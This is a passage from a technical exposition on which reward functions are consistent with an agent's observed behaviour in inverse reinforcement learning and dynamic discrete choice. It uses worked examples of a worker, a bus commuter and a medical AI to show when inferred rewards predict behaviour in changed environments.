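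Each potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent enters the state, and once with a minus sign and the same discount, when it leaves, so all the terms cancel except the first and last. The last term is multiplied by $\gamma^T$, which shrinks to zero as the path gets longer, leaving a total change of $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on where the agent started, so it is the same for every policy and doesn't change their ranking.

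Suppose that we give the worker's junior post a potential of 0 and her senior post a potential of 10. The rewards become

- $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$ for staying in the junior post,
- $0 + 9 - 0 = 9$ for moving up,
- $2 + 9 - 10 = 1$ for staying in the senior post,
- $0 + 0 - 10 = -10$ for moving down.

Staying in either post forever is now worth 10. From the junior post, moving up and staying there is worth $9 + 0.9 \times 10 = 18$, so she still prefers to move up. From the senior post, moving down and straight back up is worth only $-10 + 0.9 \times 18 = 6.2$, so she still stays.

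The new rewards suggest a very different person. The original worker valued the senior post twice as much as the junior one and gained nothing from the move itself. The new worker values a year in either post equally, but gains a great deal from a promotion and would find a demotion terrible.

The penalty for moving down is needed to keep her behaviour the same. Without it, she could collect the bonus of 9 for moving up every other year by moving down and up again. That would be worth about 47 from the junior post, compared with 27 for moving up and staying. With the shaped rewards, going up and coming back down gives $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$, as it did before.

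Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If we know nothing more about the environment, potential shaping and multiplying all the rewards by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

Adding the same number to every reward is a special case. For the worker, a potential of −10 in both posts adds 1 to each reward. This relies on the process never ending. If it can end, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) requires the final state to have a potential of zero, which rules out a constant bonus. If each year of work became more rewarding, a worker who could retire would have a reason to do so later.

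The two workers assign the same total utility to every career that begins in the junior post, so even an experimenter who offered them lotteries over entire careers couldn't tell them apart. For somebody who only wants to know which careers they would choose, the difference between their reward functions seems to be only a matter of notation.

But they get that utility at different times. When the original worker takes the senior post, her prospects rise from 18 to 20, while the other worker's fall from 18 to 10 because the best part is over. Her manager might reasonably want to know which description fits her, but watching her for longer wouldn't help him or her find out.

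### Rewards that depend on luck

A reward can also depend on which state comes next, and this hides more. Suppose that a man takes the bus to work, which gets him there on time with probability 0.75, and that being late has no further consequences. Here are three possible reward functions for the bus journey:

| | On time | Late | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| He hates being late | 4 | −8 | 1 |
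| He doesn't care | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| He likes being late | −2 | 10 | 1 |

A commuter decides whether to take the bus before he knows if it will be late, so only the expected reward affects his decision. Skalse and Abate use the term *S′-redistribution* for moving reward between possible next states while keeping each action's expected reward the same under the agent's beliefs. If the agent gives a next state zero probability, the reward for reaching it can take any value without affecting the agent's choices.

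We can learn more by watching him choose between the bus and walking, which has different odds of making him late, if we assume that lateness is equally bad however he travels. Without this assumption, being late by bus and being late on foot have their own rewards, which we can redistribute separately.

Unlike potential shaping, redistribution can hide a disagreement about which outcomes are better. The three men would disagree about whether a punctual journey is better than a late one, and would choose differently if offered either one for certain, but the bus company doesn't offer that choice. Redistribution also depends on the odds, so their disagreement stays hidden only as long as their beliefs about the bus stay the same.

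### How much do different kinds of agent reveal?

Both changes are invisible changes to a utility function, like those in the examples of Mr Smith and the umbrella walker. We can treat a whole policy as a single act. For each transition, we add up the probabilities that the policy leads to it at each step, discounting later steps. The totals form a list for each policy, and the earlier test for invisible changes applies to these lists as it did to the lists of probabilities.

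The worker's case has four rewards, but the lists for her possible policies vary in only two dimensions. That leaves two independent changes to the rewards that don't show in her behaviour, one for the potential of each post. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that when the agent can reach every state, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution across next states and multiplication by a positive number.

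An observer sees the policy an agent follows but not how the agent ranks all the other policies, so how much the observer learns about the reward function depends on how the agent chooses. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which reward functions produce the same behaviour under each of the three models of choice that researchers use most.

A Boltzmann-rational agent calculates the value of each action, assuming it acts optimally afterwards, and chooses actions with probabilities given by a softmax of those values. For a known softmax temperature, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and redistribution.

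**Maximum causal entropy agents.** This agent maximises its expected reward plus a bonus for the randomness (entropy) of its own policy. Its policy is also a softmax, but it allows for its own randomness when it plans ahead. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. If the traveller knows that they sometimes miss connections, they might sensibly take the direct train. As before, the only changes to the reward function that leave the agent's behaviour the same are potential shaping and redistribution.

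Neither agent's choices reveal the potentials, because shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. The odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference between their values, so shaping doesn't change these odds.

**Optimal agents.** This agent only takes actions that are exactly optimal, and it reveals much less. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ have the same optimal policies if and only if we can find a number $\psi(s)$ for each state such that

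$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\right] \le \psi(s),$$

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$. The numbers $\psi(s)$ are the values of the states under $R_2$. We can choose them freely, and then make every other action worse by as much or as little as we like.

For example, suppose moving down paid the original worker 3 instead of 0. If she is an exact maximiser, she still never moves down, because that would be worth $3 + 0.9 \times 18 = 19.2$ and staying is worth 20. But her ranking of other policies changes. If she starts in the junior post, switching posts every year used to be worth 0 and is now worth about 14, which is more than the 10 from never moving. An observer who sees only her best policy can't detect this change. If she chose by softmax, she would now move down more often, and the observer could work out the new reward from the size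 of the increase.

Ng and Russell's condition allowed the zero reward, but Skalse and Abate's result for optimal agents excludes it because they assume the observer sees every optimal action in each state. An indifferent worker would sometimes stay in the junior post and sometimes give up the senior one, so a worker who never does either isn't indifferent. If the agent might instead break ties by habit, the observer can't tell a habit from a preference. Skalse and Abate prove that the agent's behaviour then doesn't even determine which policies are optimal for it.

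### Counting the missing numbers

Economists had independently reached similar conclusions in their work on dynamic discrete choice, which uses the same model to study decisions with long-term effects. But they explain randomness differently. They assume that the agent always takes the best action, and that its choices look random because the observer can't see some temporary influences on them. For example, the worker might stay junior for a year because a colleague she likes has just joined the team.

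Write $Q(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is the passing influence on that action. If these influences are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value distribution, the probabilities come out as a softmax:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q(s,a')/\tau\right)}$$

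The temperature $\tau$ measures the strength of the passing influences that the observer can't see. Rawat and Rust show that the formula for $Q$ is also the same for an agent that responds to these influences as for a maximum causal entropy agent. The entropy bonus in the maximum causal entropy model equals the average benefit of being able to respond to the influences in the other model. An agent that likes to be unpredictable will therefore produce the same data as one that always has a reason the observer can't see. They find the second account more natural for people, since it is unclear why anybody would care about the entropy of their own policy.

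As with single acts, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one action over another in the same state gives the difference in their values, but the observer can't compare values between states. Rawat and Rust credit this result to Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), as well as to Ng, Harada and Russell.

A policy also contains too few numbers to determine the rewards. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|S||A|$ rewards to find, even after we average over the next states. The policy gives only $|A|-1$ independent numbers in each state, because the action probabilities sum to one. Its total is therefore $|S|(|A|-1)$, which is $|S|$ too few. For the worker, the policy gives two numbers for four rewards. With 100 states and 5 actions, it gives 400 numbers for 500 rewards.

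The missing share is smaller when there are more actions, but it still matters because it includes one number for each state, and together these numbers determine how good it is for the agent to be in one state rather than another. Economists usually fill the gap by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state.

### Any value function fits

Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can choose the missing numbers freely. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any list of values $V(s)$. For a maximum causal entropy agent with a known temperature, there is exactly one reward function that produces both:

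$$r(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

To check that it works, add the discounted value of the next state to this reward. The last term cancels, which leaves $Q(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a\mid s) + V(s)$. Putting this into the softmax formula gives back the policy $\pi$, because $V(s)$ is the same for every action in the state and drops out. The value of the state, for this kind of agent, is

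$$\tau \log \sum_a \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\tau\right) = V(s) + \tau \log \sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = V(s),$$

since the probabilities sum to one and the logarithm of one is zero.

The simplest choice is to set every value to zero. The reward is then just $\tau \log \pi(a\mid s)$, so the observer can always explain the data by taking the logarithm of the probabilities and calling the result a reward function. This describes an agent that gives no thought to the future, because all states are equally good, and that likes each action exactly as much as it needs to in order to take it as often as it does. (For a Boltzmann-rational agent, we first have to subtract the largest logarithm in each state, because that agent plans as if it will always take its best action later.)

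Suppose the worker is a maximum causal entropy agent with a temperature of 1. With her original rewards, she moves up in 59 percent of the years she starts in the junior post and stays in 97 percent of the years she starts in the senior post. The table gives three reward functions that produce these frequencies.

| | Original | Shaped | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying junior | 1 | 1 | −0.88 |
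| Reward for moving up | 0 | 9 | −0.53 |
| Reward for staying senior | 2 | 1 | −0.03 |
| Reward for moving down | 0 | −10 | −3.39 |
| Value of the junior post | 18.84 | 18.84 | 0 |
| Value of the senior post | 20.34 | 10.34 | 0 |

The values in the first two columns are a little higher than before because they include the entropy bonus. The last column is also a case of potential shaping, applied to the original rewards with each post's potential set to its value to the worker, 18.84 or 20.34. The reward for each action then includes the future value she expects from it.

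Accurate predictions in the same environment don't show which reward function is right. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and Rawat and Rust report that it correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the paths held back for testing. If we replaced the fitted rewards with the logarithms of the model's own probabilities, it would make the same predictions, but it would describe drivers who value each turn for its own sake and don't care whether they arrive.

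## When do the remaining differences change what the agent would do?

A taxi driver who wants to reach the destination and one who likes each turn for its own sake would take the same routes through Pittsburgh as long as the city stayed the same. If it changed, their routes might differ, depending on the kind of change.

### While the environment stays the same

Skalse and Abate show that, for agents that choose by softmax, every reward function in the identified set ranks all policies in the same order, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. An observer can therefore use any of these reward functions to judge any plan in that environment, including plans the agent would almost never follow.

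If the agent always acts optimally, the reward functions in the identified set have the same best policies, but some rank the other policies differently. The only exception is an environment with one state and two actions. The differences matter when the agent can no longer follow its best policy. Take the worker from the previous section, who gains 1 from staying junior for a year, 2 from staying senior and 0 from moving, and whose best policy would be the same if moving down gained her 3. Suppose her employer now makes everyone who moves up one year move down the next. If moving down is worth 0, she should stay in the junior post, but if it is worth 3, she should move up at every opportunity.

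### When the same action leads somewhere else

Suppose instead that the employer refuses all promotions. The worker can still apply, but she stays in the junior post either way. Under her original rewards, she gains nothing in a year when she applies and 1 in a year when she doesn't, so she would stop applying.

The shaped rewards, 1 for staying junior and 9 for moving up, explained her earlier behaviour equally well. If we read the 9 as a reward for the action of applying, she would now apply every year for ever, because that is worth 90 and staying put is worth 10. If we read it as a reward for the transition from the junior post to the senior one, she no longer gets it, because that transition no longer happens. The shaping term for ending the year where she started is $0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$, so a failed application is worth nothing to her and she stops applying.

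Shaping written on transitions is therefore safe under any change in where actions lead. The potentials cancel along every possible path, however likely the path is. Trouble comes from averaging over next states to get a reward that depends only on the state and the action:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{\text{old}}(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The old transition probabilities are now built into the reward. Once the real ones change, the potentials no longer cancel.

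Assigning rewards to transitions still doesn't solve the observer's problem. While every application succeeded, failure had zero probability, so the reward for a failed application could have been anything without affecting the worker's choices. The observer has no evidence that it is 0 rather than 9. The same redistribution hid the bus commuter's feelings about being late.

Skalse and Abate illustrate redistribution with an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to land on the square to its right, the one diagonally up and to the right, or the one diagonally down and to the right. It slips in the same way in the other directions. One reward function might give it 1 for landing on any of the three squares to its right and −1 for any of the three to its left. Another might give it −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal square on that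 side, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both functions, trying to go right is worth 1 on average, trying to go left −1, and trying to go up or down 0, so the agent behaves the same way. If the floor were dry and the agent always landed on the square it aimed for, it would go right under the first function and left under the second.

### When the agent becomes more or less patient

A new discount factor causes problems even for shaping written on transitions. The potentials cancelled because the agent gained $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ on entering a state and lost $\Phi(s')$ one step later, when it counted for exactly $\gamma$ times as much. If the agent now discounts by $\delta$ instead, the extra terms add up to

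$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma - \delta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

The new sum depends on which states the agent visits, so it can change which policy is best.

Suppose the worker's employer promotes people again, but her discount factor has fallen from 0.9 to 0.4. With the original rewards, staying junior is worth 1.67 and moving up for good is worth 1.33, so she would stay where she is. With the shaped rewards, moving up is worth 9.67 because she gets the 9 immediately, so she would move up.

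A much smaller change in patience can alter the worker's behavior if the potentials are larger in magnitude. If the senior post has a potential of −100 instead of 10, her rewards become 1 for staying junior, −90 for moving up, 12 for staying senior and 100 for moving down. At a discount factor of 0.9, she behaves as before. At 0.89, moving up and staying senior is worth 7.09, while staying junior is worth 9.09, so she stays junior. A worker with the original rewards would still move up.

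### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Skalse and Abate prove that these examples are typical under all three usual models of choice. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, the identified set contains reward functions with different optimal policies in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided that the agent's action affects the next state from at least one state.

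To find out how different these reward functions can be, we need a way to measure the difference. Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading. Multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the numbers a great deal and the preferences not at all, while two reward functions with numbers very close to zero can rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore standardise the reward functions before comparing them, and call the result a STARC distance (for "standardised reward comparison"). They remove everything that potential shaping or redistribution could have added to a reward function $R$, which leaves $c(R)$, and then divide by its length so that units don't matter. Their standard version of the distance is

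$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac12 \left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert.$$

A single choice between lotteries is a simple example, because only a constant has to be removed. The umbrella walker's utilities were 10, 7 and 0. A second walker, who has utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and takes the umbrella at a credence of one half, is at a distance of 0.11 from the first. Someone who loves getting soaked, with utilities of 0, 3 and 10, is at the maximum distance of 1 from the first walker.

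A distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in exactly opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also show that if $d(R_1,R_2)$ is small, someone who chooses between policies by $R_2$ can lose only a small part of the gap in $R_1$ value between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, some choice based on $R_2$ would lose a large part of that gap.

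These results depend on the environment, because the transition probabilities and the discount factor determine what $c$ removes. In the environment where the observer watched a softmax agent, any two reward functions in the identified set are at a distance of 0. When Skalse and Abate measure the same set in an environment with different transition probabilities, its diameter is 1. This means that, whatever the agent did, the set contains pairs of reward functions as close to exact opposites as we like. Changing the discount factor has the same effect, and even the smallest change to either is enough.

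### How bad is the worst case?

This result is about the most extreme reward functions in the identified set, which can be very strange, so it doesn't rule out ever using an inferred reward function in a new environment.

The commuter gains $1+k$ from a punctual bus journey and $1-3k$ from a late one, for some $k$. The bus is on time with probability 0.75, so the expected reward is 1 for any $k$. If the probability rises to 0.76, the expected reward becomes $1 + 0.04k$. The man who hates being late has a $k$ of 3 and now values the journey at 1.12, while the man who likes being late has a $k$ of −3 and values it at 0.88. Neither is likely to change his plans. One percentage point would have a large effect only if $k$ were about 1,000, in which case the commuter would gain 1,001 from a punctual journey and lose 2,999 from a late one. An observer who is willing to rule out such people can predict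 the effects of small changes fairly well. The worker whose behaviour changed at a discount factor of 0.89 was similarly unusual, with a loss of 90 from being promoted.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyse the worst case. They sketch a more probabilistic approach, which assumes that the true reward function is probably simple and that the observer favours simple functions when fitting the data. The inferred function would then probably be close to the true one, if simple reward functions that fit the same behaviour never differ much. That seems a reasonable hope for small changes. The approach helps less when an action leads somewhere completely new, because the worker's original and shaped rewards are about equally simple, yet she should apply under one and not under the other.

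### Predictions that hold for every reward function

Economists usually want to predict the effects of a particular change, such as a tax or a subsidy, so they need to know only whether all the reward functions in the identified set imply the same effects. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) works out when they do.

To illustrate these results, suppose the worker chooses by softmax with a temperature of 1. The previous section gave three reward functions that explain her behaviour: the original, the shaped version and the logarithms of her choice probabilities. The table shows how often each one predicts that she will move up, or apply to move up, in the years she starts in the junior post.

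| Change | Original | Shaped | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Nobody may stay in the senior post | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Staying senior brings an extra reward of 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| The reward for staying senior doubles | 93% | 82% | 58% |
| The employer refuses all promotions | 27% | over 99.9% | 59% |
| Her discount factor falls to 0.4 | 36% | 99% | 59% |

The three functions agree when the employer removes an option or adds a fixed amount to a reward. Neither change affects the transition probabilities or the discount factor, so the potentials still cancel. They no longer cancel if the employer doubles a single reward, because that also doubles the shaping term in that reward while leaving the other shaping terms unchanged.

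Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the prediction is always safe when an action is removed and everything else stays the same. If only the rewards change, the prediction is safe for all transition probabilities when the change adds amounts that the observer can specify in advance, multiplies every reward by the same number, or adds the same amount to every reward. Other changes to the rewards need special conditions on the transition probabilities. Economists often study subsidies that cover a percentage of some cost. If they have never observed the cost, they can't specify how much money the subsidy adds, so the prediction needs these special conditions.

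An example from American farming shows that these differences matter in practice. Landowners decide whether to plant crops, and switching a field from one use to another is expensive. Scott's earlier model set some of the switching costs to zero because there was little evidence about them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues rejected those zeros after adding data on farmland resale prices, which they treated as a measure of how much owners value having a field in each condition. Both models predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in what crops earn. But if replanting becomes more expensive, as it would under a fertiliser tax, the models predict opposite changes in land use.

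An observer who assumes more about the rewards can predict the effects of some changes in transition probabilities. For example, a firm's profits might depend on demand through a known formula, while the firm has no influence on demand. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that economists can then predict how the firm would respond to more volatile demand, even if they don't know its fixed costs. The prediction depends on the formula being accurate. When the reward functions imply different answers, the observer may still be able to limit the range. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) finds that data alone give a single answer to only a small set of questions, but that mild assumptions gradually narrow the range of answers to others, including questions about average welfare.

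The logarithms in the last column describe the worker's motives poorly, but they are useful in practice. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under the logarithms as under the true rewards. An analyst can therefore estimate how often people choose each option, take logarithms, and calculate what would happen if a website removed an option or a hospital stopped offering a treatment, without finding the true rewards. If Pittsburgh closed a street, the two kinds of taxi driver would take the same detours. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that the method fails in general if the discount factor or the transition probabilities change. If a familiar turn now led to a different part of the city, drivers who like the turn would keep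 making it, while drivers who want to reach their destination would look for another route.

### Beliefs about what has never happened

These predictions assume that the agent knows what has changed. If nobody tells the worker that promotions have ended, she will at first keep applying in 59 percent of her junior years, whatever her reward function is.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study the opposite of the problem we have considered so far: the observer knows the agent's utility function but not its causal model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what. They assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it.

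In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. A patient's blood pressure also affects recovery. Treatment A works for 60 percent of patients and treatment B for 40 percent, so the system prescribes A. It then has to treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40 percent of the original patients had naturally. Which treatment will it choose?

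The second drug changes nothing for the 40 percent of patients who would have had that blood pressure anyway. In the data, A works for all of them and B for half, so they contribute 40 percentage points to A's success rate and 20 to B's. The other 60 percent have never had this blood pressure, and the system could believe anything about how they would respond. It could therefore expect A to work for 40 to 100 percent of people on the second drug, and B for 20 to 80 percent.

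A's lowest rate minus B's highest is $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$, so the system might expect A to do worse than B by up to 0.4. B's lowest rate minus A's highest is $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$, so the system might instead expect B to do worse than A by up to 0.8. The observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two complete causal models that fit all the data equally well. In one, A works for 80 percent of people on the second drug and B for 20 percent. In the other, A works for 40 percent and B for 80 percent.

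The observer could make a firm prediction if the new situation were more familiar. If the right blood pressure had occurred naturally in 80 percent of the original patients, and the treatments worked for the same shares of them as before, A's success rate would be at least 80 percent and B's at most 60 percent, so the system would choose A. Observing the system in several environments where it is grounded can also narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if it learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, no amount of data from the original environment rules out either treatment.

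The two models of the medical system give the same frequency for each combination of treatment, blood pressure and recovery, and differ only in what they predict would happen if somebody intervened on blood pressure. To know an agent's beliefs exactly, an observer must therefore also know what the agent expects from interventions that neither of them has ever seen. An observer who knew the agent's utility function perfectly, but only its credences about familiar situations, could still be unable to predict what it would do next.

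If the utility function is uncertain too, the range widens further. Suppose the system has learned to pursue its own notion of health, which agrees with recovery in at least 90 percent of the cases where a patient recovers, whatever the treatment and blood pressure. The limits of −0.4 and −0.8 then become −0.64 and −0.82.

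## Which further observations narrow the set of utility functions?

The worker's original and shaped rewards explain her usual behaviour equally well, but they predict very different behaviour if her employer starts refusing all promotions. An observer who sees what she does after that can rule out at least one of them.

### A second environment

Suppose she knows about the new rule and applies in 26.9 percent of her junior years. She now stays in the junior post whether or not she applies, so her odds of applying depend only on the immediate rewards. With a temperature of 1, the reward for applying minus the reward for not applying is $\log(0.269/0.731) = -1$.

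The observer can now go back to her earlier behaviour. When promotions were available, she moved up 58.7 percent of the time, which gives log odds of 0.35. Those odds combined the immediate loss of 1 with the discounted gain from holding the senior post:

$$0.35 = -1 + 0.9\,[V(\text{senior}) - V(\text{junior})]$$

The senior post must therefore be worth 1.5 more to her than the junior one. The observer can combine this difference with her choice frequencies to work out that staying senior for a year is worth 1 more to her than staying junior and 2 more than moving down. This determines all four rewards except for a constant added to each. If staying junior is worth 1, they are the original 1, 0, 2 and 0.

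Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for maximum causal entropy agents with a known temperature. If an observer sees two agents with the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, either no reward function fits both agents or the observer can determine it up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "sufficiently different" into a condition that a computer can check. Write $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ for the tables of transition probabilities under action $a$ in the two environments. The reward function is fixed up to a constant if and only if

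$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1.$$

The matrix has one column for the value of each state in each environment. Each row represents an equation requiring one action in one state to have the same reward in both environments. The rank is the number of independent equations. It is one less than the number of columns because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour. In the worker's case, the matrix has four columns and a rank of three.

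The observer also has four equations, one more than needed, and so could find that no single reward function fits. This check is useful when the two agents are different people, who may not want the same things.

The result assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the worker minds having an application refused, we can infer from her 26.9 percent how she feels about refused applications, but successful ones could have a different reward.

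### A change in patience

Observing the worker at two discount factors avoids this problem, because the odds of each outcome stay the same. Rolland and colleagues show that the rank condition then simplifies. The observer subtracts each action's transition table from that of the first action and stacks the results, and the stack must have rank $|S|-1$. For the worker, there is only one difference to take:

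$$T_{\text{stay}} - T_{\text{move}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

This has rank 1, as required, so any two different discount factors would be enough in principle.

In practice, the discount factors should be far apart. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated frequencies can become large errors in the rewards if the equations are nearly redundant. Suppose the observer knows how often the worker stays in each post at a discount factor of 0.9, but misestimates the ratio of those two frequencies by 1 percent at a second discount factor. The inferred reward for moving up, relative to staying junior, is then wrong by less than 0.01 if the second discount factor is 0.4, but by 0.8 if it is 0.89. Statistical errors shrink only with the square root of the number of observations, so the observer would need thousands of times as much data at 0.89 to match the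 accuracy at 0.4.

The observer must also know both discount factors. But according to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that experts with different planning horizons can reveal their discount factors as well as their rewards.

### Things the agent can't influence

If part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions, no number of environments is enough to identify its reward function. Suppose the economy booms or slumps whatever the worker does. We can add 100 to all her rewards in boom years without changing her behaviour, because every policy gains the same amount on average. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward function with such a variable is never identifiable up to a single constant, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment and affects everything else.

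This is the same ambiguity as Mr Smith's unknown wish about his wife's operation. It doesn't harm predictions as long as the agent never gains influence over the variable. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which any reward function that fits two experts will lead to the best policy in a third environment, even if the reward remains uncertain.

### Environments that the observer designs

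Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities, and an agent that always acts optimally and whose rewards depend only on the state. Their procedure first finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the candidates and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates. With 1,000 states, it takes ten rounds to find the best state and ten more to find the worst.

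The experimenter then lets the agent choose, in every other state, between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best state or the worst one. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, the probability of the best state at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Binary search finds all the indifference points to within 0.001 in about ten rounds, so the whole procedure takes about thirty environments.

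Amin and Singh concede that few experimenters have this much control, and they also study an experimenter who can only add walls to a maze. An agent that always walks to square $x$ might also like square $y$, but less. Suppose that in a new maze, where $x$ is eleven steps away and $y$ is four, the agent goes to $y$ and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.8 and no other rewards in the maze, $y$ must be worth at least $0.8^7$ times as much as $x$, or about a fifth.

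A greedy rule for choosing the mazes always picks the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of reward functions. This rule provably does nearly as well as the best possible plan if it can use a logarithmic factor more mazes. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing, the best method that used a single maze still had an average maximum error of more than 5.

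### What a deadline reveals

One environment can be enough if the agent's time in it is limited. Suppose the worker will retire at a fixed date. In her last year, the value of holding the senior post next year is zero, so she moves up only 27 percent of the time, as she did when promotions were impossible. In the year before, she moves up 43 percent of the time. From this difference, the observer can infer that one final year in the senior post is worth 0.81 more to her than one in the junior post, and can then work out all four rewards.

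Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study maximum causal entropy agents in environments where each action has only one possible result and the agent can get from anywhere to anywhere else. They prove that the agent's choices under a long enough deadline reveal its rewards up to a constant if and only if the environment is *aperiodic*, meaning that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. An environment where the agent can stay put somewhere is aperiodic, because staying put is a loop of length 1. They therefore recommend that a neuroscientist studying what a mouse values build a maze in which it can sit still.

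Suppose instead that the employer moves the worker to the other post every year and she decides only how to do each job. We can add 9 to all her rewards in junior years and subtract 10 from all her rewards in senior years. With a discount factor of 0.9, all careers of the same length that start in the same post then change in value by the same amount, so her choices don't reveal which set of rewards she has.

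Kim and colleagues leave open what happens when actions have uncertain results. Cao and colleagues extend the result to many such cases, for example when each state has enough actions with independent effects on what comes next. The observer has to know what the agent gains at the deadline and assume that the yearly rewards stay the same. If the worker's pension depended on her final post, her choices in the last year would reflect the pension as well as that year's reward.

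### Assuming that some rewards are known

Observers who can't change the environment can instead assume, as economists usually do, that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the *anchor action*. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces the identification result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Write $a_s$ for the anchor in state $s$. The values of the states must then satisfy

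$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s') - \tau \log \pi(a_s\mid s).$$

This gives one equation for each state, which is exactly enough to find the values and then the other rewards. For example, if we correctly assume that the worker's reward for moving is 0 in either direction, the equations are $V(\text{junior}) = 0.9\,V(\text{senior}) + 0.533$ and $V(\text{senior}) = 0.9\,V(\text{junior}) + 3.386$. Solving them gives the true values, $V(\text{junior}) = 18.84$ and $V(\text{senior}) = 20.34$, and the other two rewards are then 1 and 2.

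Now suppose instead that *staying* has a reward of 0 in either post, on the grounds that nothing happens in those years. The same method gives 8 for moving up and −11 for moving down. These rewards predict exactly the behaviour we observed. But they predict that if the employer refused all promotions, she would apply in 99.97 percent of her junior years, when the true figure is 27 percent. They also imply that she is much worse off after a promotion.

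The observer can't detect this mistake from the original data, because an anchor supplies exactly as many numbers as are missing, so any choice of anchor rewards fits. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the assumption so that the observer needs to know only the average reward in each state under some reference policy, but the original data can't reveal an error in those averages either.

An anchor is more credible when the agent can leave. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on readers of serialised fiction, who can stop reading at any point. If we set the reward for stopping to 0 and assume no rewards come after it, the value of being at a chapter is $-\log$ of the share of readers who stop there. If 5 percent stop at one chapter and 20 percent at the next, the two chapters have values of 3.0 and 1.6. With a discount factor of 0.9 per chapter, the first chapter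 has an immediate reward of 1.5, and the rest of its value comes from later chapters. This still assumes that stopping is equally attractive at every chapter, which would be wrong if readers were busier on some days.

Van der Laan and colleagues have also recently improved the estimates themselves, by showing how to use flexible machine-learning models of behaviour and still obtain valid confidence intervals. The estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of observed trajectories, so halving it takes four times the data. If the anchor is wrong, more data makes the estimates more precise but doesn't correct them.

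### Assuming that the rewards are simple

Observers can also assume that the reward depends only on the state, and the agent's choices can show that this assumption is false. If the worker's reward depended only on the post she held at the start of the year, she would face the same choice of next year's post from either one, so she would choose the senior post equally often from both. But she chooses it 59 percent of the time from the junior post and 97 percent from the senior one, so no reward of this kind fits.

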